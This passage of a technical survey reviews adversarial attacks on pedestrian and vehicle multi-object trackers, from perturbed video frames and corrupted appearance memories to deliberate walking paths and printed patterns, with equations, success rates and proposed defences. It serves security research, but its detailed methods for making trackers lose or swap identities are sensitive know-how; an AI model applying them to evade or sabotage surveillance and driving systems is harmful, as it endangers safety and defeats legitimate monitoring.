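Suppose the woman's box is 40 pixels wide and moves right at 4 pixels per frame, and the filter predicts its centre at 204. The attacker hides the true box and creates a false one centred at 184. The false box has an IoU of 0.33 with the prediction, just enough for a match in a tracker that requires at least 0.3. If the filter moves its position estimate 70% of the way to the false box and changes its speed estimate by half the 20-pixel gap, it places her at 190, moving left at 6 pixels per frame.

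The attack then stops. The detector finds the woman at 208, but the filter predicts 184. The IoU between the two boxes is only 0.25, so the tracker rejects the match, and the old track moves another 10 pixels away from her in every frame. A filter that gave more weight to its own predictions would have shifted less, so the attacker would have needed to alter another frame or two.

The attacker wants the largest shift that the tracker will still accept as a match. Shifting against the direction of travel works best because it changes the speed most.

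Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 driving clips, hand-picked from a random sample of 100. Altering one frame succeeded 50% or 30% of the time, depending on a noise setting in the filter, and altering three succeeded nearly 100% of the time. However, each clip had one target vehicle, the tracker matched boxes only by overlap, and they altered the frames digitally.

Zhou and colleagues ran the attack on pedestrians and found it less effective. With three altered frames, it changed the ID numbers of 68% of people on MOT17 for both ByteTrack and SORT, and of 58–59% on the more crowded MOT20. With one altered frame, it changed 25% and 37% of ID numbers on CenterTrack, which has no Kalman filter to disrupt.

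In *Supplementary Materials for FnF Attack* (2023), Zhou and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why the attack is less effective in crowds. Each person needs a separate shifted box, so the changes needed for neighbours conflict. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap heavily, because they are usually duplicates. But Zhou and colleagues attacked everyone in view at once, which is harder than attacking a single target, as Jia and colleagues did.

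### Swapping two people as they cross

*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, by Lin, Chen and colleagues, describes an attack that exploits the moment when one person passes another. Their bounding boxes overlap, so each box is a plausible match for both tracks, and a small change to the video can make the tracker swap their identities.

The attack has two parts. The first targets FairMOT, a tracker whose network outputs both boxes and embeddings. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the embeddings stored for two tracks, $f_1$ and $f_2$ the new embeddings of the two people, and $s$ the cosine similarity. The attacker lowers

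$$L=\big[s(a_1,f_1)-s(a_2,f_1)\big]+\big[s(a_2,f_2)-s(a_1,f_2)\big]$$

If each person has a similarity of 0.9 to their own track and 0.5 to the other, $L$ is 0.8. Once $L$ is negative, the appearance scores favour the swapped assignment.

The second part of the attack moves the boxes. The detector produces a map of likely centres, and the attack lowers the score at each person's true centre while raising it at a point slightly closer to the other person's predicted position. It repeats this in small steps until the tracker makes a mistake. ByteTrack doesn't use embeddings, so Lin and colleagues used only this part against it.

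The attacker runs a copy of the tracker and alters up to 20 frames, stopping when the copy makes a tracking error. After a swap, the tracker updates each track with the other person's position and, in FairMOT, appearance. In one example, two people kept each other's ID numbers until the end of the video.

The table shows success rates for three attacks under the same conditions. The last column gives the average number of frames altered in successful Tracklet-Switch attacks.

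| Tracker | Videos | Hiding | Shifted box | Tracklet-Switch | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT | MOT15 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 4.25 |
| FairMOT | MOT17 | 82.8% | 79.2% | 91.0% | 4.74 |
| FairMOT | MOT20 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 96.5% | 3.94 |
| ByteTrack | MOT15 | 85.1% | 81.9% | 89.9% | 4.09 |
| ByteTrack | MOT17 | 70.4% | 67.5% | 91.1% | 4.17 |
| ByteTrack | MOT20 | 61.9% | 58.7% | 94.8% | 3.46 |

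The claimed success rate of over 95% with four altered frames holds only for FairMOT on MOT20. The average over all six rows, weighted by the number of tracks attacked, is about 94%. The frame count also excludes failed attacks. When Lin and colleagues limited attacks on FairMOT to one altered frame, 14–19% succeeded, and with up to five frames, 63–75% did.

These rates cover only people who had been in view for at least ten frames and then overlapped somebody else with an IoU above 0.2. Lin and colleagues report that about 80% of people in most scenes, and up to 90% in MOT20, meet these conditions. The attack therefore suits busy places, since it needs a second person to swap identities with.

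### Surrounding a person with false boxes

Zhou and colleagues created F&F (false negatives and false positives), an attack that hides each person's true box and creates four smaller false boxes around it. The attacker needs the detector's weights but doesn't need to know how the tracker matches boxes.

The false boxes must be close enough to the true one for the tracker to accept them, yet far enough apart that the detector doesn't discard them as duplicates. In the main tests on ByteTrack and SORT, each false box was meant to have an IoU of 0.43 with the true box, above both trackers' minimum for a match. Any two false boxes were meant to have an IoU of at most 0.33, well below the 0.7 at which the detector removed duplicates.

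During the attack, one false box takes over the woman's old number and the other three start new tracks. When the true box returns, the tracker can match it to any of the four tracks. If each match were equally likely, she would get a new number 75% of the time. CenterTrack's measured rates were close to that, at 74.4% on MOT17 and 75.1% on MOT20.

CenterTrack starts a new track at the first detection, so altering one frame is enough. ByteTrack and SORT wait for a further detection, so Zhou and colleagues altered three frames. ByteTrack then changed 85.0% of identity numbers on MOT17 and 88.6% on MOT20, and SORT changed 78.3% and 87.6%.

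Just adding many false boxes is less reliable. Daedalus, an older attack that fills the frame with very small false boxes, changed 81.0% of ByteTrack's identity numbers on MOT20 but only 6.3% of SORT's. SORT rejected most of the small boxes because it requires more overlap for a match.

F&F leaves traces, though. On MOT17, it raised the number of separate identities in ByteTrack's output from 1,739 to 3,105, which would give anyone monitoring that number reason to investigate.

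### Corrupting the stored appearance

In *BankTweak*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) attack the feature bank, their term for the embeddings that trackers such as Deep SORT store for each track. The attack alters these embeddings without moving the detection boxes, and makes two people swap identity numbers in five frames.

Suppose the woman is number 1 and a man nearby is number 2. The attacker prepares two dummy embeddings, X and Y, that resemble neither of them. The table shows what each person's re-ID embedding resembles in each frame. The pictures look almost unchanged to a human viewer.

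| Frame | The woman resembles | The man resembles | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Correct |
| 2 | The man | Y | Correct |
| 3 | X | The woman | Correct |
| 4 | Y | Himself (unaltered) | Swapped |
| 5 | Herself (unaltered) | X | Swapped |

In frame 1, neither person matches any stored embedding, so the tracker falls back on box overlap. It assigns the right numbers and stores X in track 1 and Y in track 2. In frame 2, both people resemble an embedding in track 2, but the man's match to Y is closer. He keeps number 2, and the woman gets number 1 through box overlap. Her track now contains an embedding that resembles the man. In frame 3, the tracker adds an embedding that resembles the woman to the man's track.

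The attack in frame 4 exploits the Hungarian algorithm, which minimizes the total distance across all pairs. In an example from Shin and colleagues, the correct assignment has cosine distances of 0.9 for the woman and 0.02 for the man, a total of 0.92. The swapped assignment has a distance of 0.07 for each, a total of 0.14. The tracker therefore swaps their identities, even though the man's image is unaltered and matches his own track almost perfectly.

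After frame 5, each person's most recent genuine embedding is stored in the other person's track. People look most like they did a moment ago, so each person keeps matching the wrong track without any further attack.

Shin and colleagues tested three trackers that store appearance, Deep SORT, StrongSORT and MOTDT. On MOT17, IDF1 fell from 79.8 to 58.0 for Deep SORT, from 75.4 to 61.8 for StrongSORT and from 71.8 to 57.8 for MOTDT. On MOT20, the three scores fell by 17 to 27 points. When the researchers left out frames 4 and 5, Deep SORT's score on MOT17 fell only to 77.5.

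The BankTweak paper reports that its attack is up to 11.8 times as effective as earlier attacks. That figure comes from tests against StrongSORT on MOT17, where BankTweak caused a loss of 13.57 points and F&F a loss of 1.15. But the tests used the widest possible motion cut-off, so the tracker never ruled out a match because of distance. This setting helps BankTweak, which needs the two people to be possible matches for each other's tracks, and weakens F&F and the shifted-box attack, which rely on moving a track too far from its person. Even with this advantage, BankTweak led F&F by only 27.3 points to 19.8 against Deep SORT on MOT20.

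The evidence that the swap lasts is also weak. Each test clip had 30 frames and the attack covered frames 15 to 19, so only 11 clean frames followed. Each track held at most 14 genuine embeddings when the attack began, while Deep SORT can store 100. A fuller memory would contain more poses, and one of them might match the woman better than her latest picture does, especially after she has been briefly hidden from the camera.

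### What each study counts as a success

| Attack | Altered frames | Definition of success or harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker hijacking | 1–3 | The object matches no existing track once the attack stops | Nearly 100% with three frames |
| Tracklet-Switch | Up to 20 | The person's boxes no longer join the original track | 90–96% of eligible people |
| F&F | 1 or 3 | The person has a new number soon after the attack | 74–89% of people |
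| BankTweak | 5 | IDF1 falls in the clean frames of each clip | 14–27 points |

The effect of these choices is clearest for hiding. In tests of ByteTrack on MOT17 and MOT20, hiding succeeded at most 4% of the time for Zhou and colleagues but 62–93% of the time for Lin and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues hid everyone for a fixed one or three frames, while Lin and colleagues chose people who overlapped someone else and could continue the attack for up to 20 frames. When a hidden person is beside someone else, the tracker may well join the hidden person's track to the other person's box. So the usual claim that hiding a person achieves little holds for someone walking alone, but much less for someone in a crowd.

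No definition in the table requires a second person to receive the first person's number. Wang and colleagues object that the earlier attacks' success measures don't distinguish losing a suspect from giving the suspect's number to an innocent person. Tracklet-Switch and BankTweak both aim for full swaps, but neither reports how often these occur. Wang and colleagues' own attack transfers an identity through movement alone, without changing the images.

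### When the tracker also compares appearance

F&F largely fails against FairMOT at its normal settings, where it changed only 4.65% of numbers on MOT17. FairMOT stores one averaged embedding per track and updates it with each match:

$$\bar e_t=\beta\,\bar e_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the new embedding and $\beta$ is normally 0.9. After three altered frames, $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the stored embedding still dates from before the attack, so the woman still resembles her old track when her true box returns. With $\beta$ at 0.5, only 12.5% is left, and F&F's success rate rose to 58.25%.

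An attacker can also target the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues' F&F attack succeeded 51.14% of the time at FairMOT's normal setting when they made the false boxes look like the true person to the re-ID network.

Appearance matching protects much less against identity swaps when people cross. Lin and colleagues attacked FairMOT on MOT17 by moving boxes without trying to change the embeddings. The attack succeeded 51% of the time with up to five altered frames and 90% with up to 20. In one of their examples, the embeddings matched the wrong person more closely at the crossing even before the attack. A crop of two overlapping people contains parts of both, so its embedding doesn't reliably indicate which person the box belongs to.

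The protection also varies between trackers. With the widened motion cut-off, F&F reduced StrongSORT's IDF1 on MOT20 by only 2.7 points, compared with 19.8 for Deep SORT. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to Deep SORT matching recently seen tracks first, which lets false boxes take over older tracks.

For BankTweak, the dependence runs the other way. It needs stored embeddings to corrupt, so it has nothing to attack in SORT or ByteTrack.

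### Trackers that detect and match in one network

Some newer trackers keep a "track query" for each person, a list of numbers that encodes the person's appearance and movement. One network takes in the queries and the next frame, finds each person again and updates their query, without a Kalman filter or a separate matching step.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents two attacks on five of these trackers. The flooding attack creates false tracks that persist. The tracker has room for only a limited number of queries, so false tracks can push out real ones. The memory attack shrinks a person's updated query towards zero and makes it differ from the previous one, so that the tracker can't link the person to their earlier track.

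The table shows the trackers' HOTA scores on MOT20. HOTA combines how well a tracker finds people with how consistently it identifies them. Each attack altered one frame at a time, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

| Tracker | No attack | Shifted box | F&F | Daedalus | Memory attack | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.1 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 29.3 | 56.7 | 29.6 |
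| MeMOTR | 69.6 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 37.7 | 57.7 |
| Samba | 62.5 | 54.7 | 60.1 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 46.9 |
| CO-MOT | 64.3 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 33.5 | 49.3 | 33.4 |

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for older trackers are ineffective against these, but their results only partly support this. F&F and the shifted box did almost nothing to MOTRv2, but F&F lowered MeMOTR's score by 25 points. Daedalus did as much damage to MOTRv2 and CO-MOT as the flooding attack did. The new attacks did clearly more damage than the older ones to MeMOTR and Samba, which keep a longer memory of each person.

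A single altered frame can have a lasting effect on such a tracker. In one MOT17 video, the flooding attack altered frame 10, and MeMOTR dropped every track in the next frame. MeMOTR started no new tracks until frame 25, although the video was clean again by then. SORT would have started to recover as soon as its detector found people again. This is a single example, and the average scores don't show how long other failures lasted.

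It is also unclear why flooding works. On MeMOTR, raising the confidence of unused queries alone reduced the HOTA score on MOT17 to 41.0. The full attack, which also makes the false tracks imitate real ones, reduced it to 41.4, but the imitation did help against Samba and CO-MOT.

### Who could rewrite the video?

Nearly all of these results require an attacker who can intercept the video feed and alter it before it reaches the tracker. The attacker also needs the detector's weights. BankTweak requires the re-ID network's weights as well, and Tracklet-Switch requires a running copy of the whole tracker. Wang and colleagues argue that these requirements limit the attacks' practical impact.

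Shin and colleagues describe a case in which the attacker intercepts packets between a camera and a CCTV server. But Bouzidi and colleagues needed about 3 seconds to compute the changes to each frame on one graphics card, which is about 90 times too slow for a live feed at 30 frames per second. F&F normally takes 150 steps per frame. A ten-step version still changed 69.5% of ByteTrack's identity numbers on MOT17, but only with false boxes chosen to suit that tracker. The attacker could delay the feed to gain time, but an operator might notice. The attacker would also have to compress the altered video again, which changes the pixel values.

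Someone with this much access could instead replay old footage, which needs no knowledge of the tracker. But a faintly perturbed video still shows what really happened, so an operator who watches it sees nothing wrong. Faint perturbations make the most sense for recorded footage that somebody will later search by computer. An insider could then spend hours on a few frames and test the result on a copy of the tracker.

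Jia and colleagues designed their attack to work as a physical patch on a car, but they tested it only in edited video. Wang and colleagues point to later work that casts doubt on whether one patch can erase a true box and create a false one at the same time. PapMOT, another attack on multi-object trackers, uses printed patterns.

Bouzidi and colleagues simulated interference with the camera itself, which would not require access to the feed. Sound waves shake the camera's stabilizer and blur the picture, or electromagnetic signals add coloured stripes. Disrupting three frames at a time lowered HOTA on MOT20 by 5 to 6 points for MOTRv2 and by 13 to 19 for MOTR. They kept the blur and stripes within ranges that earlier researchers had produced on real cameras, but they did not attack a real camera feeding a tracker.

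## Confusing identity assignment through movement alone

An attacker without access to the video feed can still confuse a tracker by the way they walk past the camera. Wang and colleagues presented such an attack, AdvTraj, which doesn't alter any images, at a security conference in December 2024. The attacker moves in a way that the Kalman filter predicts badly while close to another person, and the tracker swaps their ID numbers.

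### Why the tracker accepts the swap

SORT and its successors assume that people keep moving at a constant velocity. This is nearly true over one frame. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) reports that objects in the MOT17 training videos move an average of 1.93 pixels horizontally and 0.65 vertically between frames. But when a walker suddenly changes speed, the tracker briefly keeps predicting the old motion. This does little harm if she is alone, because there is no one else to match to her track.

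Next to a second person, the error can change the assignment. Let $a$ and $b$ be the detected boxes of the attacker and the target, $A$ and $B$ the boxes predicted for their tracks, and $d$ the cost of a pairing (1 minus the IoU). The tracker prefers the swap if

$$d(a,B)+d(b,A)<d(a,A)+d(b,B)$$

Suppose the woman on the concourse has number 1 and a man near her has number 2. She changes speed, and the costs are now:

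| | Track 1 (hers) | Track 2 (his) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Man | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The correct assignment costs 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the swapped one costs 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The Hungarian algorithm takes the lower total, so the tracker swaps both people, although the man is closer to his own track than to hers. A tracker that accepted the best single match first would have given him track 2 and left her with track 1. (It would make other mistakes.)

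Wang and colleagues add two conditions that keep a third person from fitting either track better. In practice, they drop both conditions because they assume that bystanders move predictably.

### Computing a path

The Hungarian algorithm's output jumps from one assignment to another, so an attacker can't follow its gradient. AdvTraj instead lowers the cost of the swapped assignment. The attacker controls only their own position, but this determines both their current box and, through the filter, where the tracker expects them next. The loss has a term for each:

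$$L=d(a_t,\hat b_t)+d(\hat a_{t+1},\hat b_{t+1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the attacker's box in frame $t$, and the hats mark predicted boxes. The first term makes the attacker fit the target's track. The second makes the attacker's track fit the target's expected position in the next frame.

In each frame, the attack uses the gradient of this loss to choose a step along the ground, limited to a realistic walking or running speed. It uses a camera model to convert ground positions into boxes in the image. The IoU gives no gradient when boxes don't overlap, so Wang and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the boxes' centres.

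The attack requires precise movement and continuous computing, so it suits a robot or a self-driving car better than a pedestrian. For people, Wang and colleagues derived two simpler manoeuvres from the computed paths. Both rely on an abrupt change of speed near the target.

### Results in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested the computed paths in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 100 random starts in each of three scenes. In one scene, a surveillance camera is mounted high above a walking area. In the others, a car's camera films people crossing in front of it or walking parallel to its path. The simulator supplied exact bounding boxes, and both walkers looked identical. An attack counted as successful only if the walkers' identity numbers swapped and stayed swapped.

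The attacker had full knowledge of SORT. The other five trackers were tested on paths computed against SORT. The table gives the attack's success rates and, in brackets, the error rates for random crossing paths without an attack.

| Tracker | Surveillance | Car, parallel | Car, crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% (0%) | 100% (6%) | 100% (15%) |
| ByteTrack | 89% (0%) | 66% (5%) | 45% (16%) |
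| OC-SORT | 92% (0%) | 69% (3%) | 69% (15%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% (0%) | 80% (4%) | 74% (15%) |
| BoT-SORT | 74% (0%) | 79% (10%) | 78% (12%) |
| StrongSORT | 84% (0%) | 85% (2%) | 77% (6%) |

The bracketed rates count a transfer in either direction, a looser criterion than a full swap, so the comparison slightly understates the attack's effect.

The last three trackers in the table also compare appearance. Wang and colleagues conclude that ByteTrack and OC-SORT, which don't compare appearance, resist the attack better. That holds in both car scenes but not in the surveillance scene, where BoT-SORT and StrongSORT had the lowest rates. Identical walkers are the worst case for appearance matching, but the attack could still work on visibly different people when Wang and colleagues replayed the paths with 25 combinations of outfits. The simulator offered only a limited range of clothing, however.

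They also connected the parallel scene to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a single demonstration. After the identity transfer, Apollo attached the attacker's past movement to the target, predicted that the target would step into the road, and braked hard.

### Results with human walkers

In the surveillance trials, research team members walked across a terrace below a rooftop camera. The target walked straight ahead at a steady speed, and the attacker performed one of the two manoeuvres without seeing the tracker's output. Wang and colleagues then ran all six trackers with a real detector on the recorded video.

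Here, a transfer in either direction counted as a success because one walker often hid the other, which can make a tracker lose a track even without an attack. The rates would probably be lower under the stricter definition used in simulation. Brackets again show the rate without an attack.

| Tracker | Similar clothing | Distinct clothing |
|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
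| OC-SORT | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The highest rate was 45%, compared with 14% without an attack. Deep OC-SORT also reached 45% in the parallel car scene, compared with 20% without an attack.

Distinct clothing halved Deep OC-SORT's rate, but some of that drop may be chance, because ByteTrack's rate also fell by 10 points even though it did not use clothing in these tests. The evidence that clothing matters is a little better in the crossing scene, where distinct clothing lowered BoT-SORT's rate from 37.5% to 17.5% under attack and from 10% to 2% without one. The camera there was at the height of a car's bonnet, so the two walkers' boxes overlapped more than they did from the roof.

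The 45% maximum applies only to walkers and these six trackers. Wang and colleagues report separately that the manoeuvres succeeded 50–75% of the time against Deep SORT, which also made errors in 22.5–40% of ordinary crossings. With two cars, OC-SORT failed in 10 of 15 trials, but the paper gives no failure rate for the same test without an attack.

### Losing a number or passing it on

StrongSORT sometimes lost track of the attacker in the surveillance trials, despite its 0% transfer rate. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that the attacker's ID number changed in 60% of one set of surveillance trials with StrongSORT and in 80% with BoT-SORT. The transfer rates beside these figures are 0% and 5%, which match those from the trials with distinct clothing.

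These changes are identity switches, and they are transfers only if one person's old number passes to the other. In the worked example, suppose the woman's box fits neither predicted track well enough for the tracker to accept a match. The man keeps number 2 and the woman gets number 3, which is a switch but not a transfer because track 1 stays unmatched until it expires.

To break the link to their earlier movements, a person needs only an identity switch, so StrongSORT protects less than its 0% suggests. But the appendix gives no switch rate for ordinary walking. In half the real trials, the target stood between the attacker and the camera, so some of these switches may come from occlusion rather than the change of speed.

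It is also unclear why StrongSORT avoided transfers. Wang and colleagues credit its modified Kalman filter and Gaussian-smoothed interpolation, which fills gaps in a track with a smooth curve. The second explanation is doubtful because Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *StrongSORT*, describe interpolation as part of an extended, offline version called StrongSORT++. Wang and colleagues also list an IDF1 of 82.3 for the tracker they tested, which is the score Du and colleagues report without interpolation.

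The modified filter could plausibly help. It sets the assumed measurement noise to

$$\tilde R=(1-c)R$$

where $R$ is the usual noise and $c$ is the detector's confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, the assumed noise falls to a tenth, so the filter follows a sudden change of speed sooner. On ordinary videos this left IDF1 unchanged at 79.7, but those tests had no attacker.

Appearance may matter more than motion. StrongSORT's matching cost is 98% appearance and 2% motion, so a bad motion prediction barely changes which match ranks first. Two people in black clothes still differ in build and hair, but the simulated walkers were identical, and StrongSORT failed 84% of the time in that simulation. Deep SORT also ranks matches by appearance but did badly, possibly because it stores past embeddings, and the embedding of a single crop that shows both people can match the wrong person. StrongSORT instead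 keeps a running average in which each new crop counts for only 10%.

StrongSORT is also slow. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, it ran at 7.5 frames per second on MOT17, compared with 29.6 for ByteTrack. On the more crowded MOT20, it ran at 1.5.

### Occlusion

Cao and colleagues found that most errors of motion-based trackers occur when a person is hidden and changes speed or direction at the same time. The filter then has no detection to correct it, and any error in its speed estimate adds to the position error in every frame. By their formula, one pixel of noise in the position grows to about 14 pixels after ten hidden frames. (They say the shift can be as large as the person, but a pedestrian near the camera is about 50 pixels wide, so that would take more noise.)

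OC-SORT corrects its motion filter when it finds a lost person again. It draws a path between the last sighting and the new one and reruns the filter along it. But this correction comes after matching, so if the tracker has already matched the track to the wrong person, it reruns the filter along a path to that person. In the surveillance trials, OC-SORT did about as badly as plain SORT.

### Adding depth

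Defences that look for altered images cannot detect this attack, because it changes no pixels. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the tracker depth information instead, since boxes that overlap in the image may belong to people who are metres apart. Suppose the man in the example is well behind the woman, and a depth term adds 0.1 to each correct pairing and 0.4 to each swapped one. The correct total becomes 1.2 and the swapped total 1.7, so both people keep their numbers. If they are equally far from the camera, depth adds about the same to every pairing and the swap still happens.

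Trackers can estimate depth from a single camera. In *Depth-Aware Scoring and Hierarchical Alignment for Multiple Object Tracking*, Khanchi, Amer and Poullis (2025) run a pretrained depth model on each frame, make a histogram of the depths inside each box, and include the similarity between histograms in the matching score. On DanceTrack, a set of videos of similar-looking dancers, this and a finer measure of overlap together raised IDF1 by 3.54% over an earlier tracker, DiffMOT.

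This method requires a depth model and a second model that outlines each person. The same researchers warn in *Fast Self-Supervised depth and mask aware Association for Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) that depth estimates become noisy in difficult light or on surfaces with little texture. Their later tracker did not beat the best ones on MOT17, where people mostly walk in straight lines. *PD-SORT* (2025), which adds approximate depth cues to OC-SORT, reports gains over OC-SORT on MOT17 and MOT20. All these tests used ordinary footage, so they are only indirect evidence of how the trackers would handle a person who moves deliberately to confuse them.

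### Adding cameras

Cameras with overlapping views can place people on a shared map of the floor, where two people who overlap in one view are usually apart. *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (Hernandez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an IDF1 of 96.5% on WILDTRACK, a multi-camera benchmark, but only 41.7% on another benchmark, SCOUT. The system ran on 100 cameras at 30 frames per second.

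Their system needs each camera's calibration, meaning its exact position, angle and lens properties. Getting these usually takes manual work, such as filming a checkerboard, according to *Calibration-Free 3D Multi-Camera People Tracking for Indoor Environment* (2026), which tries to infer them from the video instead. The system must match people across cameras as well as within each one (*Beyond the Survey*, 2026). A few pixels of vertical jitter in the image can also become a large displacement on the ground, according to *On-the-Fly Homographies Calibration for Multi-Camera Tracking* (2026). That paper's tracker still combines motion and appearance costs and solves the assignment with the Hungarian algorithm, so in principle a sudden change of speed can still mislead it when two people are close together.

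### Better motion models

Wang and colleagues also propose replacing the standard Kalman filter with an extended Kalman filter, which handles curved motion, or a particle filter, which follows many possible paths at once. Cao and colleagues explain that trackers rarely use either because the extended filter still needs an assumption about how people move and the particle filter takes far more computing.

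Networks can learn motion from data instead, but they don't always predict it better. Even on DanceTrack, where movement is far from linear, *PlugTrack* (2025) found that the Kalman filter beat learned predictors on 1,700 of 5,000 track segments. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* reports that trackers with constant-velocity filters are among the best available on MOTChallenge videos, where people mostly walk in straight lines.

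A defender could also tune the tracker to expect abrupt movement, but Wang and colleagues warn that this may cause frequent identity switches when nobody is attacking. The tuning would probably work best against the manoeuvres it was based on. An attacker who knew the new settings could compute a different path, since AdvTraj needs only the tracker's predictions and matching costs.

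## Printed patterns, projected light and thermal garments

An attacker without access to the video feed can also change the scene in front of the camera. Researchers have put computed patterns on clothing, posters and boards, and have projected patterns of light. *FlyTrap* (2025) used a patterned umbrella. Printing, distance, lighting and the camera all alter a pattern before it reaches the network. Most studies measure how well their patterns work when tested on a computer, but few measure how much of the effect remains in front of a real camera.

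### What a pattern loses on the way to the network

A digital attack sets every pixel value exactly, but a printer loses the finest detail, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and cannot reproduce every colour. The light at the scene and the camera then shift the colours, since each camera model has its own lens, resolution and colour depth. A pattern on clothing also folds and stretches as the wearer moves.

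Distance also removes detail. A pattern ten metres away covers a quarter as many camera pixels as it does at five, so each pixel averages the colours of a larger area. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that colours mix in the same way when software resizes a picture, as re-ID systems do with every crop. A flat pattern also looks half as wide when the wearer turns 60° away from the camera.

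Attacks that use physical patterns usually set no limit ε on the change to each pixel, so an attacker who wants to avoid attention has to make the pattern look like ordinary decoration. Even a pattern that works perfectly may not prevent identification, since some systems also recognise people by their face or the way they walk.

### Designing for many views at once

A pattern computed for one photograph may work only in that photograph. Expectation over transformations (EOT) instead optimises the pattern's average effect over many simulated views. Nguyen and colleagues describe physical attacks in general as minimising an average task loss plus a penalty that keeps the pattern printable. With a smoothness penalty as the second term, the attacker looks for the pattern $p$ that minimises

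$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L\big(t(M(p,x))\big)\Big]+\kappa\,\mathrm{TV}(p)$$

Here $M(p,x)$ is picture $x$ with the pattern $p$ placed on the clothing or poster, and $t$ is a random change to the result, such as in its brightness, blur or size. The loss $L$ is low when the system makes the error the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and changes, and the attacker estimates it from a small random sample at each step.

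Expectation over transformation (EOT) gives up some of a pattern's strength in its best viewing condition so that the pattern works in more conditions. Suppose that brightening one spot lowers the attack's loss by 3 when the camera sees the pattern head-on, but raises it by 1 from the side and by 1 in shade. The average loss over the three conditions falls by 1/3, so the attack brightens the spot. If brightening instead raised the loss by 2 both from the side and in shade, the average would rise by 1/3, and the attack would darken the spot even though this weakens the pattern head-on.

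The second term is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p)=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

For each pixel, $a$ is the difference between its value and that of the neighbour beside it, and $b$ is the difference from the neighbour below. In a square of 100 by 100 pixels, a fine black-and-white checkerboard scores about 14,000, while a square that is black on one side and white on the other scores 100. From far enough away, the checkerboard blurs to an even grey, but the two halves of the other square remain visible. The penalty pushes the attack towards patterns like the black-and-white halves, and the weight $\kappa$ controls how strongly it does so.

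Some attacks also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce well. Bagley and colleagues, who study person detectors, argue that total variation produces only gradual changes in colour. They group the pixels into uniform areas with hard edges, which they expect to survive changes in distance better.

### A poster that draws the tracker away

In *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, Wiyatno and Xu (2019) used EOT to design posters that make a tracker lose a person who walks in front of them. They attacked GOTURN, a single-object tracker whose weights they had. GOTURN compares a crop around the target in the previous frame with the same region of the current frame and directly outputs the corners of the target's new bounding box.

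GOTURN replaces its image of the target in every frame, while SiamFC keeps the first one. Once GOTURN's box has slipped onto the poster, it compares the next frame with an image of the poster, which probably helps explain why the tracker stayed so firmly on the posters.

Wiyatno and Xu computed the posters entirely in a simulator, with models of people and humanoid robots moving in front of them. They also tested which simulated conditions the attack had to vary. Using fewer backgrounds, targets or lighting conditions made little difference. A wider range of lighting or camera positions slowed the attack, and it failed completely with a poster half the normal size.

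The most effective loss function rewarded a smaller predicted box. Several losses produced posters with dark striped patches, and the tracker moved to the stripes regardless of where the person was. Posters designed to enlarge the box did worse in real tests. They made the tracker's box less accurate, but the larger box also enlarged the search area, which still contained the person, so the tracker returned to them.

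In these real-world tests, the researchers showed the posters on a screen indoors and filmed people with a drone's camera. They counted a run as a strong success if the tracker jumped to the poster and stayed there even when something briefly blocked it.

| Camera | Strong effect | Weak effect | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary drone | 57 of 80 (71%) | 13 | 10 |
| Drone following the person | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 | 7 |

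In the stationary runs, a person could recapture the tracker by completely covering the striped patch, but the tracker returned to the patch as soon as they moved away. The attack was less reliable when the drone followed the person. The drone's momentum often brought the person back into focus after a brief error, and its movement added blur and shifting reflections that the simulation had left out. With only 18 runs, the true rate of strong successes could plausibly be from about 13% to 59%.

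The runs included several posters, and Wiyatno and Xu say that only those with striped patches consistently made the tracker leave its target when the camera was stationary. The best posters may therefore have done better than 71%. The researchers measured the lighting before each test and corrected the camera's colours to match, which they describe as creating best-case conditions for the attack. They also suspect that the stripes resemble the simulated people in the tracker's training data, which would have helped the attack. In simulation, posters designed for a larger GOTURN network had only a weak effect on a smaller version.

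A printed pattern can also exploit a tracker that an attacker tampered with during training. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022), researchers pasted such a pattern on a person and filmed them with a phone. A tampered SiamFC++ tracker drew a box much smaller than the person. The paper demonstrates this on one video of a person and gives no success rate. The result is weak evidence about untampered trackers.

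### Clothing that makes one person look different to each camera

In *advPattern*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tried to design a printed clothing pattern that makes the wearer harder to match across cameras. A distinctive pattern should normally make matching easier, because it appears in both the query and the gallery images. Their design exploits differences in viewing angle and lighting between cameras, so the same print can push the embeddings from two cameras in different directions.

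Let $s$ be the similarity that the re-ID network gives to two pictures of the wearer with the pattern $\delta$ added. For evasion, the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x_o,x_-)-\beta\,s(x_o,x_+)\big]+\kappa\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$$

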